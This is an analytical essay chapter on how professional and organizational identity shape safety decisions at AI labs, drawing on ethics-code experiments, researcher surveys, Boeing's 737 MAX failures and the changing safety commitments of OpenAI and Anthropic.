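The study is still evidence that a company can change behavior without replacing its people. Longtime employees described changes in how they and their colleagues acted, though turnover and promotions must have changed the crews somewhat. Ely and Meyerson think the lesson extends to managers, scientists and lawyers, according to the British Psychological Society. They haven't shown this, and Harvard Magazine's *Manhood Reconsidered* reports that Ely called for more research into how widely the findings apply.

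### Reading a code of ethics

Cohn and colleagues thought bankers might be more honest if they took a professional oath, similar to the one doctors take, and had ethics training to support it. Software developers already have something similar in the code of ethics published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. The code includes principles such as avoiding harm and being honest.

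*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 105 professional developers and 63 software engineering students. The researchers gave them 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and told some participants to consider the code when deciding what to do. This instruction had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

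The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 168 people in two equal groups, and a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The problems were also imaginary, so nobody risked a job or a launch date by giving the ethical answer. Some developers may already have held the code's values, so it would have had little effect on their answers.

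Still, the result suggests that a document alone may do little to change conduct at an AI lab. Doctors who take an oath also spend years under senior doctors who correct them, and they can lose their licence. The developers in the experiment only read a text, which gave them no reason to think that colleagues would respect them more for following it.

### What counts as being good at the job

Only the banking and software experiments assigned people at random, which is the most direct way to show cause and effect. Both tested a very small intervention and found little or no effect. The changes among pilots and oil workers were much larger, but they came from larger programs that lasted years and altered training, promotion and authority along with identity. It is quite possible that identity had little to do with the results, and that oil workers spoke up simply because the company stopped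 punishing them for it.

Identity probably affects conduct mainly through what an occupation counts as competence. A surgeon who believes that good surgeons don't get tired loses standing by asking for a break, while a pilot trained to manage errors can say "I'm tired, watch my entries" and look professional. The two can behave differently even if they are equally brave and caring. Nuclear operators' professional standards similarly include a questioning attitude as part of doing the job well.

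Even the disputed banking result could fit. *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (Stöckl, 2015) offers another interpretation of the coin tosses, which Collins summarizes as bankers using a professional skill. The task paid only those who matched or beat a rival, and weighing risk against reward is a basic part of banking. Bankers reminded of their work may have set out to win the contest at the expense of honesty. If so, they could have cheated without thinking it was right, as long as they saw the task as one that a good banker wins.

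This reading would also explain why the code of ethics did so little. The code set out what developers ought to do, but it didn't change their idea of a good developer. A company influences that idea more through the work it praises and the people it promotes.

A lab could test the idea by choosing ten of twenty similar teams at random and telling their managers to count a serious flaw found before release as an achievement, even when it delays the launch. The other ten would keep the old criteria. If the first ten reported more real flaws over the next year, and the lab had moved nobody between teams, hiring couldn't explain the difference. The lab would need outside testers to check both sets of models, because engineers who earn credit for finding flaws have a reason to exaggerate small ones.

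## How AI researchers and engineers see their work

People who join an AI lab bring ideas about what good work is from wherever they trained, such as a university department, a start-up, or a community worried about AI catastrophe.

Four self-images are useful for thinking about technical staff: the scientist, the start-up builder, the engineer with a duty to the public, and the safety researcher. These are simplifications, and most people probably combine several. No lab is known to have counted how many of its staff identify with each.

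### Four reactions to one warning

Suppose all four work at a lab whose testers have just given the warning about bank break-ins, a week before release.

The scientist values discovery and openness, and first asks whether the result is real. This means asking how many times the testers tried and whether a search engine would have helped the intruder just as much. These questions can expose a bad test, but answering them can take up the week. The scientist may also want to publish the result, which would help other labs look for the same problem but might also help criminals.

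People who see themselves as start-up builders value speed and expect to learn from users. When warned about a safety problem, they expect to watch for it and patch it after launch. This works for a broken button, because users complain and nobody gets hurt in the meantime, but it works badly for a flaw that could lose a bank's customers their money before anyone reports it.

An engineer who feels they owe the public a safe product sees a troubling test result as a defect. They want evidence that the model is safe before releasing it, while an engineer who identifies as a builder wants evidence of danger before delaying it. If the test result is ambiguous, that difference alone could determine when the model is released.

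The safety researcher expects severe danger from AI, perhaps including systems that escape human control, and is the most likely of the four to ask for a delay. But colleagues who heard the same person worry about the last five models may discount a warning about the next one. A researcher focused on loss of control might also not object strongly to lesser harms, such as a model helping someone rob a bank.

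These reactions are guesses from what each person values, and nobody is known to have tested them on lab staff.

### Did the labs inherit their habits?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that labs with weak safety may have picked up their habits from universities and start-ups. That would explain why AI researchers and engineers see themselves as scientists or builders.

AI labs seem to have dropped the academic habit of dismissing talk of severe risks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. Those at the labs said they regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself, and one said leaders raised the dangers unprompted. Academics described a culture of skepticism in which anyone who raised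 such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Some participants also said "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. If they are right, attraction works as Schneider described, and the labs start with an atypical sample of academics.

The academic norm of openness has not carried over well to AI labs either. Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of speeding up AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, cited in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Researchers who learned at university to share their work may have little chance to share the most valuable work they do at a lab.

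The start-up half of the explanation fits the evidence better. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work at companies, including work on fairness, privacy and safety. Start-ups found it harder than large technology companies to support this work. But the studies attributed this to the struggle to survive and the lack of dedicated teams, which would put pressure on staff of any background. A lab worth over a trillion dollars can afford a dedicated team. If it still behaves like a start-up, habit becomes a more plausible explanation, though so does fear of its rivals.

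A lab could separate the effect of people's earlier careers from the effect of their current jobs by showing the same test results to former academics and former start-up employees who now do the same job. If both groups made the same recommendation, their earlier careers probably wouldn't matter much.

### What surveys of the field show

The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, covers AI researchers in general. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to answer questions in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed answers from only 4,260 people (4.3% of those invited), 77% of whom worked in universities or research organizations.

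About 3% of respondents said their biggest worry about AI was existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Another 4% worried most about how to keep AI under control or in line with human values.

The other 97% may still consider extinction possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone can put the chance at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. To learn how its staff would treat a warning, a lab would have to ask both how likely they think the harm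 is and how much priority they give it.

Two thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world effects, which seems to fit the idea that engineers have a duty to the public. But nearly a quarter of the stated worries were about what users do with AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues see some signs of a division of moral labor, in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a fuller account of the survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also reports that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

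Other experts put most of the responsibility on the companies that build general-purpose models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for these developers was 4 or 5. The rating applies to the company as a whole, so an engineer can agree with it and still leave the problem to the safety team.

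About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most things a person can. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk or control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people, but one person can hold both views. Someone who worries about AGI and is sure it is coming may want a careful lab to move quickly so that it gets there first.

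*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of what experts know about safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation).

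The least concerned people were the least familiar with safety concepts. Field suggests explaining the concepts better, but concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Field also found two opposing views of AI, as a tool that people can control and as an agent that they may be unable to control. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, industry respondents averaged 3.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 1.6 for safety researchers. But industry respondents disagreed the most that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.9 against 2.3 for academics. This suggests that people who build AI can doubt that it will cause a catastrophe and still value safety work. These results are tentative at best, because fewer than 20 respondents worked in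 industry and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

### The few glimpses inside the labs

None of these surveys shows what a typical employee of OpenAI or Anthropic thinks, let alone whether the two companies' staff differ. Field and colleagues' interviews come closer, but only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and they found some of them through a training program for AI safety researchers. That may help explain why 20 of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

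Earlier evidence came from a report for the US State Department by the company Gladstone AI, which consulted more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading labs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one unnamed employee who worried about a "lax approach to safety" and another who feared that their lab could not contain an AGI. One of the report's authors said that those who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. But worried researchers had come to take their concerns to Gladstone, so the report doesn't show how many of their colleagues felt the same. The July 2026 letter that asked for tools to slow automated AI development also doesn't show how common its signers' views are within the labs, although Fortune reports more than 1,300 signatures from lab employees.

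AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey for staff at six frontier labs. AIWI asks what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. It plans to publish a report but says it won't compare companies. This may encourage people to reply, but the report won't show whether one lab's staff are more cautious than another's.

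Labs could survey their own staff, but they rarely promise to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the labs' published safety policies, found that only xAI's mentioned surveying employees. That survey would cover employees' predictions about advances in AI rather than whether they feel able to delay a launch.

### Who counts as technical

Interviews with people in lesser-known AI jobs suggest that beliefs may matter less than status, meaning whose work colleagues respect, whose questions they answer and whose objections they take seriously. At a lab, the important divide is between capability work, which makes models more powerful, and safety work.

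For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who dealt with the possible harms of AI systems. One systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought it wasn't "technical enough". Another participant said a designer was usually left out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". These are two people's accounts, and neither worked at a company identified as a frontier lab.

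Still, this could prevent a warning. Suppose a safety team tests whether a model helps with break-ins, and a busy engineer doesn't mention that customers will be able to connect it to a web browser. The team tests the model without a browser, finds little risk and approves the model. This could happen even if everyone involved had agreed in a survey that catastrophic risks deserve attention.

Field's survey suggests one source of such attitudes. The safety researchers surveyed knew slightly less than other respondents about some standard machine-learning concepts. A capability researcher who notices such a gap may infer that the safety team won't understand the model, even if the gap is irrelevant to the team's warning.

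Deng and colleagues' review gives much broader evidence that this work ranks low. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Managers assigned engineers to the main product first, and some practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more resources. If ambitious people avoid the work, the team doing it becomes easier to dismiss, and even fewer ambitious people apply.

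In one of the studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously. Yet the complaints about its low priority continued into 2025. If people's stated beliefs were enough, AI ethics work should have received more resources.

Money, rather than snobbery, could explain much of this. Product teams often set the budget and schedule, and a test that delays a launch costs the company revenue. Status and money are also hard to separate, because managers fund the teams they respect and that funding raises a team's status. Many of the studies are about fairness or transparency, so their findings may not apply to teams that test for catastrophic risks. Safety researchers at frontier labs often train models themselves, which probably makes colleagues less likely to call them untechnical.

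The imbalance in numbers seems to exist at frontier labs as well. The columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This estimate is rough and depends on who is counted, because an engineer who spends half the week making a model refuse dangerous requests could count as safety staff, capability staff or both.

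A team with low status also has to choose its words carefully. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in the summer of 2023. None of the companies was identified as a frontier lab. One participant described their team's approach as "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The participant thought this achieved more than being ignored, which may be true, but a team that never says stop will have trouble when a model's release should be delayed.

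The same participant summed up the engineers' attitude as "we just make stuff, I'm not responsible for what people do". This is a colleague's paraphrase and may be unfair to the engineers, but it is quite different from the view of the two thirds of researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues that creators should answer for real-world effects. People may well accept that their profession is responsible for such effects without feeling responsible for the particular feature they are working on.

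Four of the 16 participants called company culture around responsible AI its "DNA". The metaphor is probably too pessimistic, since the oil company that Ely and Meyerson studied changed its culture a good deal in 15 years, but it could discourage people from trying reforms such as rewriting the promotion criteria. Most participants also spoke of responsible AI as something that "good" individuals do. Wang and colleagues warn that good intentions without expertise can do harm. A lab that is proud of its values interview could check its employees' work less carefully because it trusts their motives.

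A lab can learn more about the status of safety work from its records than from asking employees what they believe. It could check how often safety staff see a new model before its release date is set, how many people move between safety and capability teams in each direction, and which group is promoted faster. If 90% of employees said safety came first, but nobody had moved from a senior capability job into safety work in three years, the lack of moves would be more informative.

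### When models do more of the work

In all four self-images, people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision. The second figure is less reliable because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and "leading" a project is harder to define than writing code.

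Engineers still have to decide what to build, explain it to the model and accept or reject the result. Anthropic says that its engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work. It is unclear how carefully they review it, and whether they take pride in reviewing or see it as a chore.

Suppose an engineer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour and has five hours a day to do it, which is enough for 1,500 lines. If models produce 6,000 lines a day for that engineer to approve, three quarters of them get no careful human reading. Other models can check the rest, but then the engineer is trusting one model to catch another's mistakes. The engineer could easily become complacent, as a driver might in a car that does most of the driving.

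Reviewing AI-written code could also strengthen the engineer's sense of duty if a lab treated it as airlines came to treat cross-checking in the cockpit. The lab could plant known flaws in the code, count how many each reviewer finds, and promote the people who find the most. If it instead promotes those who approve the most code, it will teach everyone the start-up builder's idea of good work, whatever they believed when they joined.

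How the other self-images will change is conjecture. Fifteen participants in Field and colleagues' interviews distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. If they are right, scientists would keep choosing experiments for a while after they stopped running them. Losing the hands-on work could make them less likely to notice something odd. The fear of becoming irrelevant or losing one's job came up in six interviews. One professor predicted that companies would see people as the bottleneck and "try to remove the humans, by all means". If models also did the testing, safety researchers would face the same change and have to decide whether to trust the results.

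The idea that fewer people will make the decisions that count is also conjecture, but there is already one example. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer much use. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do, says Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. With so few people, their self-images could affect the result. Someone proud of their research might underrate a model that can do it, while someone who enjoys delegating to the model might overrate it.

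The smaller a team is, the more its mix of people depends on luck. If one employee in five would object to a dangerous shortcut, a randomly chosen team of 20 has about a 1% chance of having no one who would object. For a team of three, the chance is 51%. A lab that replaces large teams with three people and many AI agents would therefore have to choose those three more carefully, even if the outlook of its overall workforce stayed the same.

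A lab with 50 key decision-makers could assess each of them as thoroughly as Rickover assessed his officers. But most of them would already work there, probably as senior staff whom the lab hired years earlier for the capability work that models now do.

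## How a lab's idea of itself changes as it grows

Senior staff may have joined a very different organization from the one that now employs them. A lab with 200 people and hardly any customers can accurately call itself a research group. Five years later it may have thousands of employees and a product that earns billions, and its staff may disagree about what kind of organization it is. This matters for safety because how people see their organization affects which problems they consider their responsibility.

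### Homeless people in a bus terminal

Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich showed how this can happen in a 1991 study of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the agency whose staff took press criticism so personally. The agency ran three airports, the World Trade Center and a large bus terminal in Manhattan. Employees described it as an expert, ethical organization that got things fixed, and they also said it was not a social services agency.

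In 1982 more homeless people began to shelter in the bus terminal, which the agency had just enlarged and renovated. Managers saw this as a police matter and used New York's anti-loitering law to remove people. By 1985 homeless people were also sheltering in the airports and the World Trade Center. Managers now had to budget for the problem, but they were still mainly trying to get people out of the buildings.

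In 1987 the police union, in a contract dispute, gave newspapers unflattering stories about the Port Authority, and the public began to ask whether the agency was treating homeless people inhumanely. The agency formed a central team to deal with homelessness and later paid for two drop-in centers. When the city balked at running them, the agency's staff grew resigned to doing the work and even began to feel heroic about it.

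Dutton and Dukerich concluded that the agency's identity had guided its response throughout. Employees who didn't see social services as their job called the police. Once the issue threatened their belief that they were ethical and competent, they looked for a better answer.

The study covers only one organization, and a change in the law could also explain the timing. The city repealed the anti-loitering law in 1987, which made it harder for the police to clear the buildings, regardless of what anyone thought about the agency's character. Identity may better explain why the Port Authority went as far as paying for shelters than why the old policy ended.

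An AI lab could follow the same path. Suppose its staff think of it as a research organization, and users start to depend emotionally on its chatbot. The staff might leave this to customer support until journalists call the lab callous. They would then act quickly, but they could take much longer to address a danger that journalists had not noticed.

### Two answers to "who are we?"

Albert and Whetten, who defined organizational identity in 1985, also described organizations with a hybrid identity, meaning two answers to "who are we?" that don't normally go together. Their main example was the research university, which is partly like a church, devoted to ideals, and partly like a business. The two identities can coexist for years but conflict when the university has to decide whether to keep a philosophy department that loses money.

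An organization can hold two identities by having every department share both or by having each department hold one. A lab that expects all its engineers to care about both safety and sales takes the first approach, and a lab that leaves safety to a safety team is closer to the second. A separate team means that someone will always argue for safety. But if the product department grows from 30 people to 1,000 while the safety team grows from 20 to 60, the staff's usual answer to "who are we?" may change without anyone having decided that it should.

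### Boeing before and after the merger

The aircraft maker Boeing is a well-known case of a company that supposedly lost its original identity. Its founder, William Boeing, once found badly cut wooden parts in his factory, walked on them until they broke, and said he would rather close the shop than send out such work. The story comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Longtime employees told the committee that Boeing had been an engineer's paradise, where safety came first in engineering decisions.

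In 1997 Boeing merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, whose head, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president. Four years later Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its engineers, to Chicago. Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. According to employees, schedules and costs slowly replaced technical judgment in running the aircraft programs.

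The 737 MAX began as a response to a competitor. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with new engines that it said would use up to 15% less fuel. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a completely new plane was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

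The larger engines made the plane less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Several people at Boeing saw parts of this danger. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015, an engineer questioned MCAS's use of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight the system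 and end up with the plane badly out of trim. At least four Boeing employees who did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, knew about the 10-second test, and none reported it to the agency.

The 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or what the test pilot's result was. He said he had relied on the engineers' advice. None of those engineers formally reported to him.

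Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement might have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*.

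A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. In both cases MCAS had responded to a faulty sensor reading. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

### What investigators found at Boeing

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main causes the committee identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment", conflicts of interest among the employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Only one is explicitly about culture.

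Boeing had some warning from its own staff. In November 2016 it surveyed the employees who represented the FAA, asking them about "undue pressure". Of those who replied, 90% felt comfortable raising such pressure with their managers, but 39% had experienced it, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least 19% were therefore both comfortable raising it and worried about the consequences. A manager who read only the first figure would have thought there was little to fix.

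After the crashes, Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, set up an ombudsperson, and told employees to "Seek, Speak, & Listen". An expert panel ordered by Congress then examined more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and reported in 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Boeing had encouraged people to speak but had done little about seeking or listening. The panel noticed this in its own meetings, where Boeing's people asked the outside safety experts hardly any questions.

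The panel asked Boeing for evidence that safety came above all other priorities and found none that matched the company's description of its commitment. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The panel also found that Boeing had restructured the unit that did work on the FAA's behalf. These changes made retaliation against the unit's members harder, but managers could still hurt them through pay and furlough rankings.

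In January 2024, shortly before the panel finished its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. NTSB investigators said that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). They also judged Boeing's safety management system inadequate for the two years before the accident, although the FAA had accepted that system in 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the investigators urged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture, and that the agency replied that it had already fundamentally changed its oversight.

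### Did the merger cause the decline?

In the popular account, McDonnell Douglas's executives took over Boeing and put accountants above engineers. Stonecipher's own words support this, as does the expert panel's account of human factors, the study of how people use machines. Boeing's specialists in this field had worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the panel called their work at that time the gold standard. Reorganization, downsizing, dispersal and the headquarters move then eroded the influence of these specialists, who might have asked how quickly a real pilot would react to MCAS.

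But Boeing chose to build the MAX 14 years after the merger and six years after Stonecipher had left. Losing American Airlines would have frightened almost any company. Boeing was also losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787 it built, which made a profitable new model more urgent. The employees who described the old Boeing contacted the committee after the two MAX crashes, so they may have remembered the past as better than it was. Two older 737s had crashed before the merger, in 1991 and 1994, and investigators eventually blamed the rudder controls, a conclusion Boeing resisted for years.

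The MCAS emails also count against the idea that accountants silenced the engineers, because much of the reassurance came from other engineers and from test pilots. The people who asked good questions still had the old professional identity, and presumably so did some of the people who told them not to worry. A company can change what its engineers do without replacing them, by changing how much time they have, whom they report to and which answers cause trouble.

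The merger probably did contribute, mainly by bringing in leaders with different priorities. Nobody can say how much, because we can't observe how Boeing would have changed under the same competition without merging. The committee is also cautious, attributing the claim to press reports and employees.

### OpenAI turns into a product company

Boeing's identity changed over decades. OpenAI's changed within a few years, and mostly among people who had just arrived.

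OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In its 2018 charter, it said that its main duty was to humanity and promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise the money that large models required. The journalist Karen Hao describes three factions in those years: one wanted to explore research ideas, one to prevent catastrophe and one to build a start-up. Altman called them "tribes" in a message to staff. The three factions match all of the four self-images of technical staff except the engineer with a duty to the public.

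In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Steven Adler describes joining OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety. The company had about 180 people, roughly 30 of them on the team that turned research into products. Job interviewers had asked him which parts of the charter he agreed and disagreed with. He describes products as an afterthought, a way to pay for the mission, and says new staff were told that OpenAI had a product arm as well as a research lab.

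About halfway through his time at OpenAI, Adler attended an offsite meeting on safety. A speaker opened it by saying, "OpenAI is not just a product company. It's also a research lab." Adler was struck by the reversal and asked who in the room had worked there before OpenAI sold anything. About four of the 60 or 70 people present had.

This is one person's memory of one meeting, and the speaker may just have been trying to reassure researchers. Adler also had a stake in the question, since he and 11 other former employees had filed a court brief in favor of keeping OpenAI under non-profit control. But the headcount supports his explanation. About 94% of the people at the offsite had known OpenAI only as a company with products, so nobody had to persuade them to give up the older identity.

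Growth then sped up. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year recalled that it had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that time. That is roughly two hires per existing employee, the ratio at which new staff outweigh the original mix. The engineer thought safety got more attention than outsiders assumed, with many people working on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer on AI systems that seek power. OpenAI's idea of safety may have changed along with its idea of itself. A company with hundreds of millions of users naturally worries about what those users do. That work is useful, but it leaves fewer people thinking about dangers that users haven't yet encountered.

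Adler's account also contains evidence for the rival view that competition matters more than identity. When another developer allowed a certain use of its models without a particular safeguard, OpenAI considered this in deciding whether to do the same, reasoning that one more company would add little harm. Even someone devoted to the charter could have reasoned this way. Adler pointed out that if every company does, standards keep falling.

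OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would keep the non-profit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. Adler had argued that the non-profit's control mattered because it restrained the company, and that nobody would bother to remove it if it didn't. Staff turnover can erase what people remember about a founding purpose much faster than it can erase a legal obligation.

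### Anthropic and the promise to stop

The people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI just as Adler arrived. About seven left at first, including two of the three main authors on the paper about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had begun to sell. Others followed over two or three months. Adler understands, secondhand by his own account, that they thought OpenAI had started selling AI before it could do so responsibly, but didn't object to selling it in principle. In later crises, people at OpenAI recalled the departures as "a time of wandering through the forest" from which the company had emerged, and so treated a dispute about safety as proof that OpenAI could survive losing people.

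Anthropic saw itself from the start as both a safety lab and a business. Its founders believed they needed the most capable models to study how to make them safe, and building such models takes a great deal of money. In 2022 the company held back a chatbot that was ready before ChatGPT came out, partly because it feared speeding up an AI race. By late 2026 it was a listed company, and it had grown so fast that at most 18% of its employees could have been there at the end of 2024. Most of the staff therefore know the cautious start-up only secondhand, although each of them passed a culture interview.

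The clearest test of this identity is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in 2023. It required stricter safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause even if others did not. It said it would instead publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and would consider delaying development if it was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

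Anthropic's main reason was that if one company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It had hoped that the original policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. Its researchers had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the tests often gave unclear results.

Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when rivals are still going, which is when Anthropic gave it up. Chris Painter of METR, who was sympathetic to parts of the new policy, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no clear moment to raise the alarm. Adler had praised Anthropic in 2025 for listing its commitments on one web page, where anyone could check them. He also wanted companies to announce prominently when they changed a commitment. Anthropic did announce this change, which is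 better than quietly ignoring the old rule, but the promise was still gone for people who had joined or trusted the company because of it.

Both sides could appeal to the founders' original idea. An employee who thinks of Anthropic mainly as the careful lab would see a broken promise, while one who thinks of it mainly as the careful lab *at the frontier* would see the change as necessary, because a lab that stops soon falls behind. Since people can use a hybrid identity to justify either decision, an outsider can't tell which one staff will support just from knowing that they sincerely believe in the mission.

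OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have different histories, reputations and hiring practices, yet both made their promises depend more on what competitors do. This is fairly good evidence that competition can outweigh a lab's idea of itself. Identity may still matter, because the two companies could apply their new rules differently.

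### Google DeepMind, a lab inside a company

DeepMind's founders started the lab in London in 2010 to solve intelligence as a scientific problem, and Google bought it in 2014. For several years its leaders sought a legal structure that would give the lab more independence, but talks ended in 2021 without one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and made the combined lab responsible for the Gemini models that Google now uses across its products.

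DeepMind didn't have to build a business to pay for its research, because Google already had one. This probably helped it keep its scientific identity for longer than OpenAI did. Its work on predicting protein shapes won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. But its leaders also gave up some control over what the research is for. When a researcher there asks what the organization needs, "the organization" could mean the lab or Google, and the two could well want different release dates.

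## When attachment to the organization helps safety and when it hides danger

A researcher at Google DeepMind may feel attached to the lab, to Google, to both or to neither. People who identify strongly with their employer, meaning that belonging to it is part of who they are, have a reason to protect it, but this can lead them to act in opposite ways when a test turns up something alarming. One engineer may report the result at once because a disaster could ruin the company, while another who identifies with it just as strongly may play the result down because a delay would drive customers away.

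### Attachment and reporting hazards

Safety citizenship means voluntary acts that make work safer, such as reporting a hazard or helping a colleague do a job safely. Tear (2023), in *Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship through the lens of social identity*, used survey data from 1,427 air traffic workers to examine how a good safety culture leads to more safety citizenship. Workers' own identification with the organization explained part of the link. How strongly they thought their colleagues identified with it explained another part, and this part was larger among workers who identified strongly with the organization themselves.

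This makes sense if people take their cue from a group they care about. A controller who cares about the organization and notices a confusing radio procedure may report it if colleagues seem committed too, because that is what "we" do. If they seem to be there only for the pay, a report looks like a waste of time. A controller who feels no attachment to the employer has less reason to follow the group's example.

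People can also misjudge their colleagues. If 80% of a lab's staff would support someone who reported a worrying test result, but most people guess that only 20% would, many would keep quiet needlessly.

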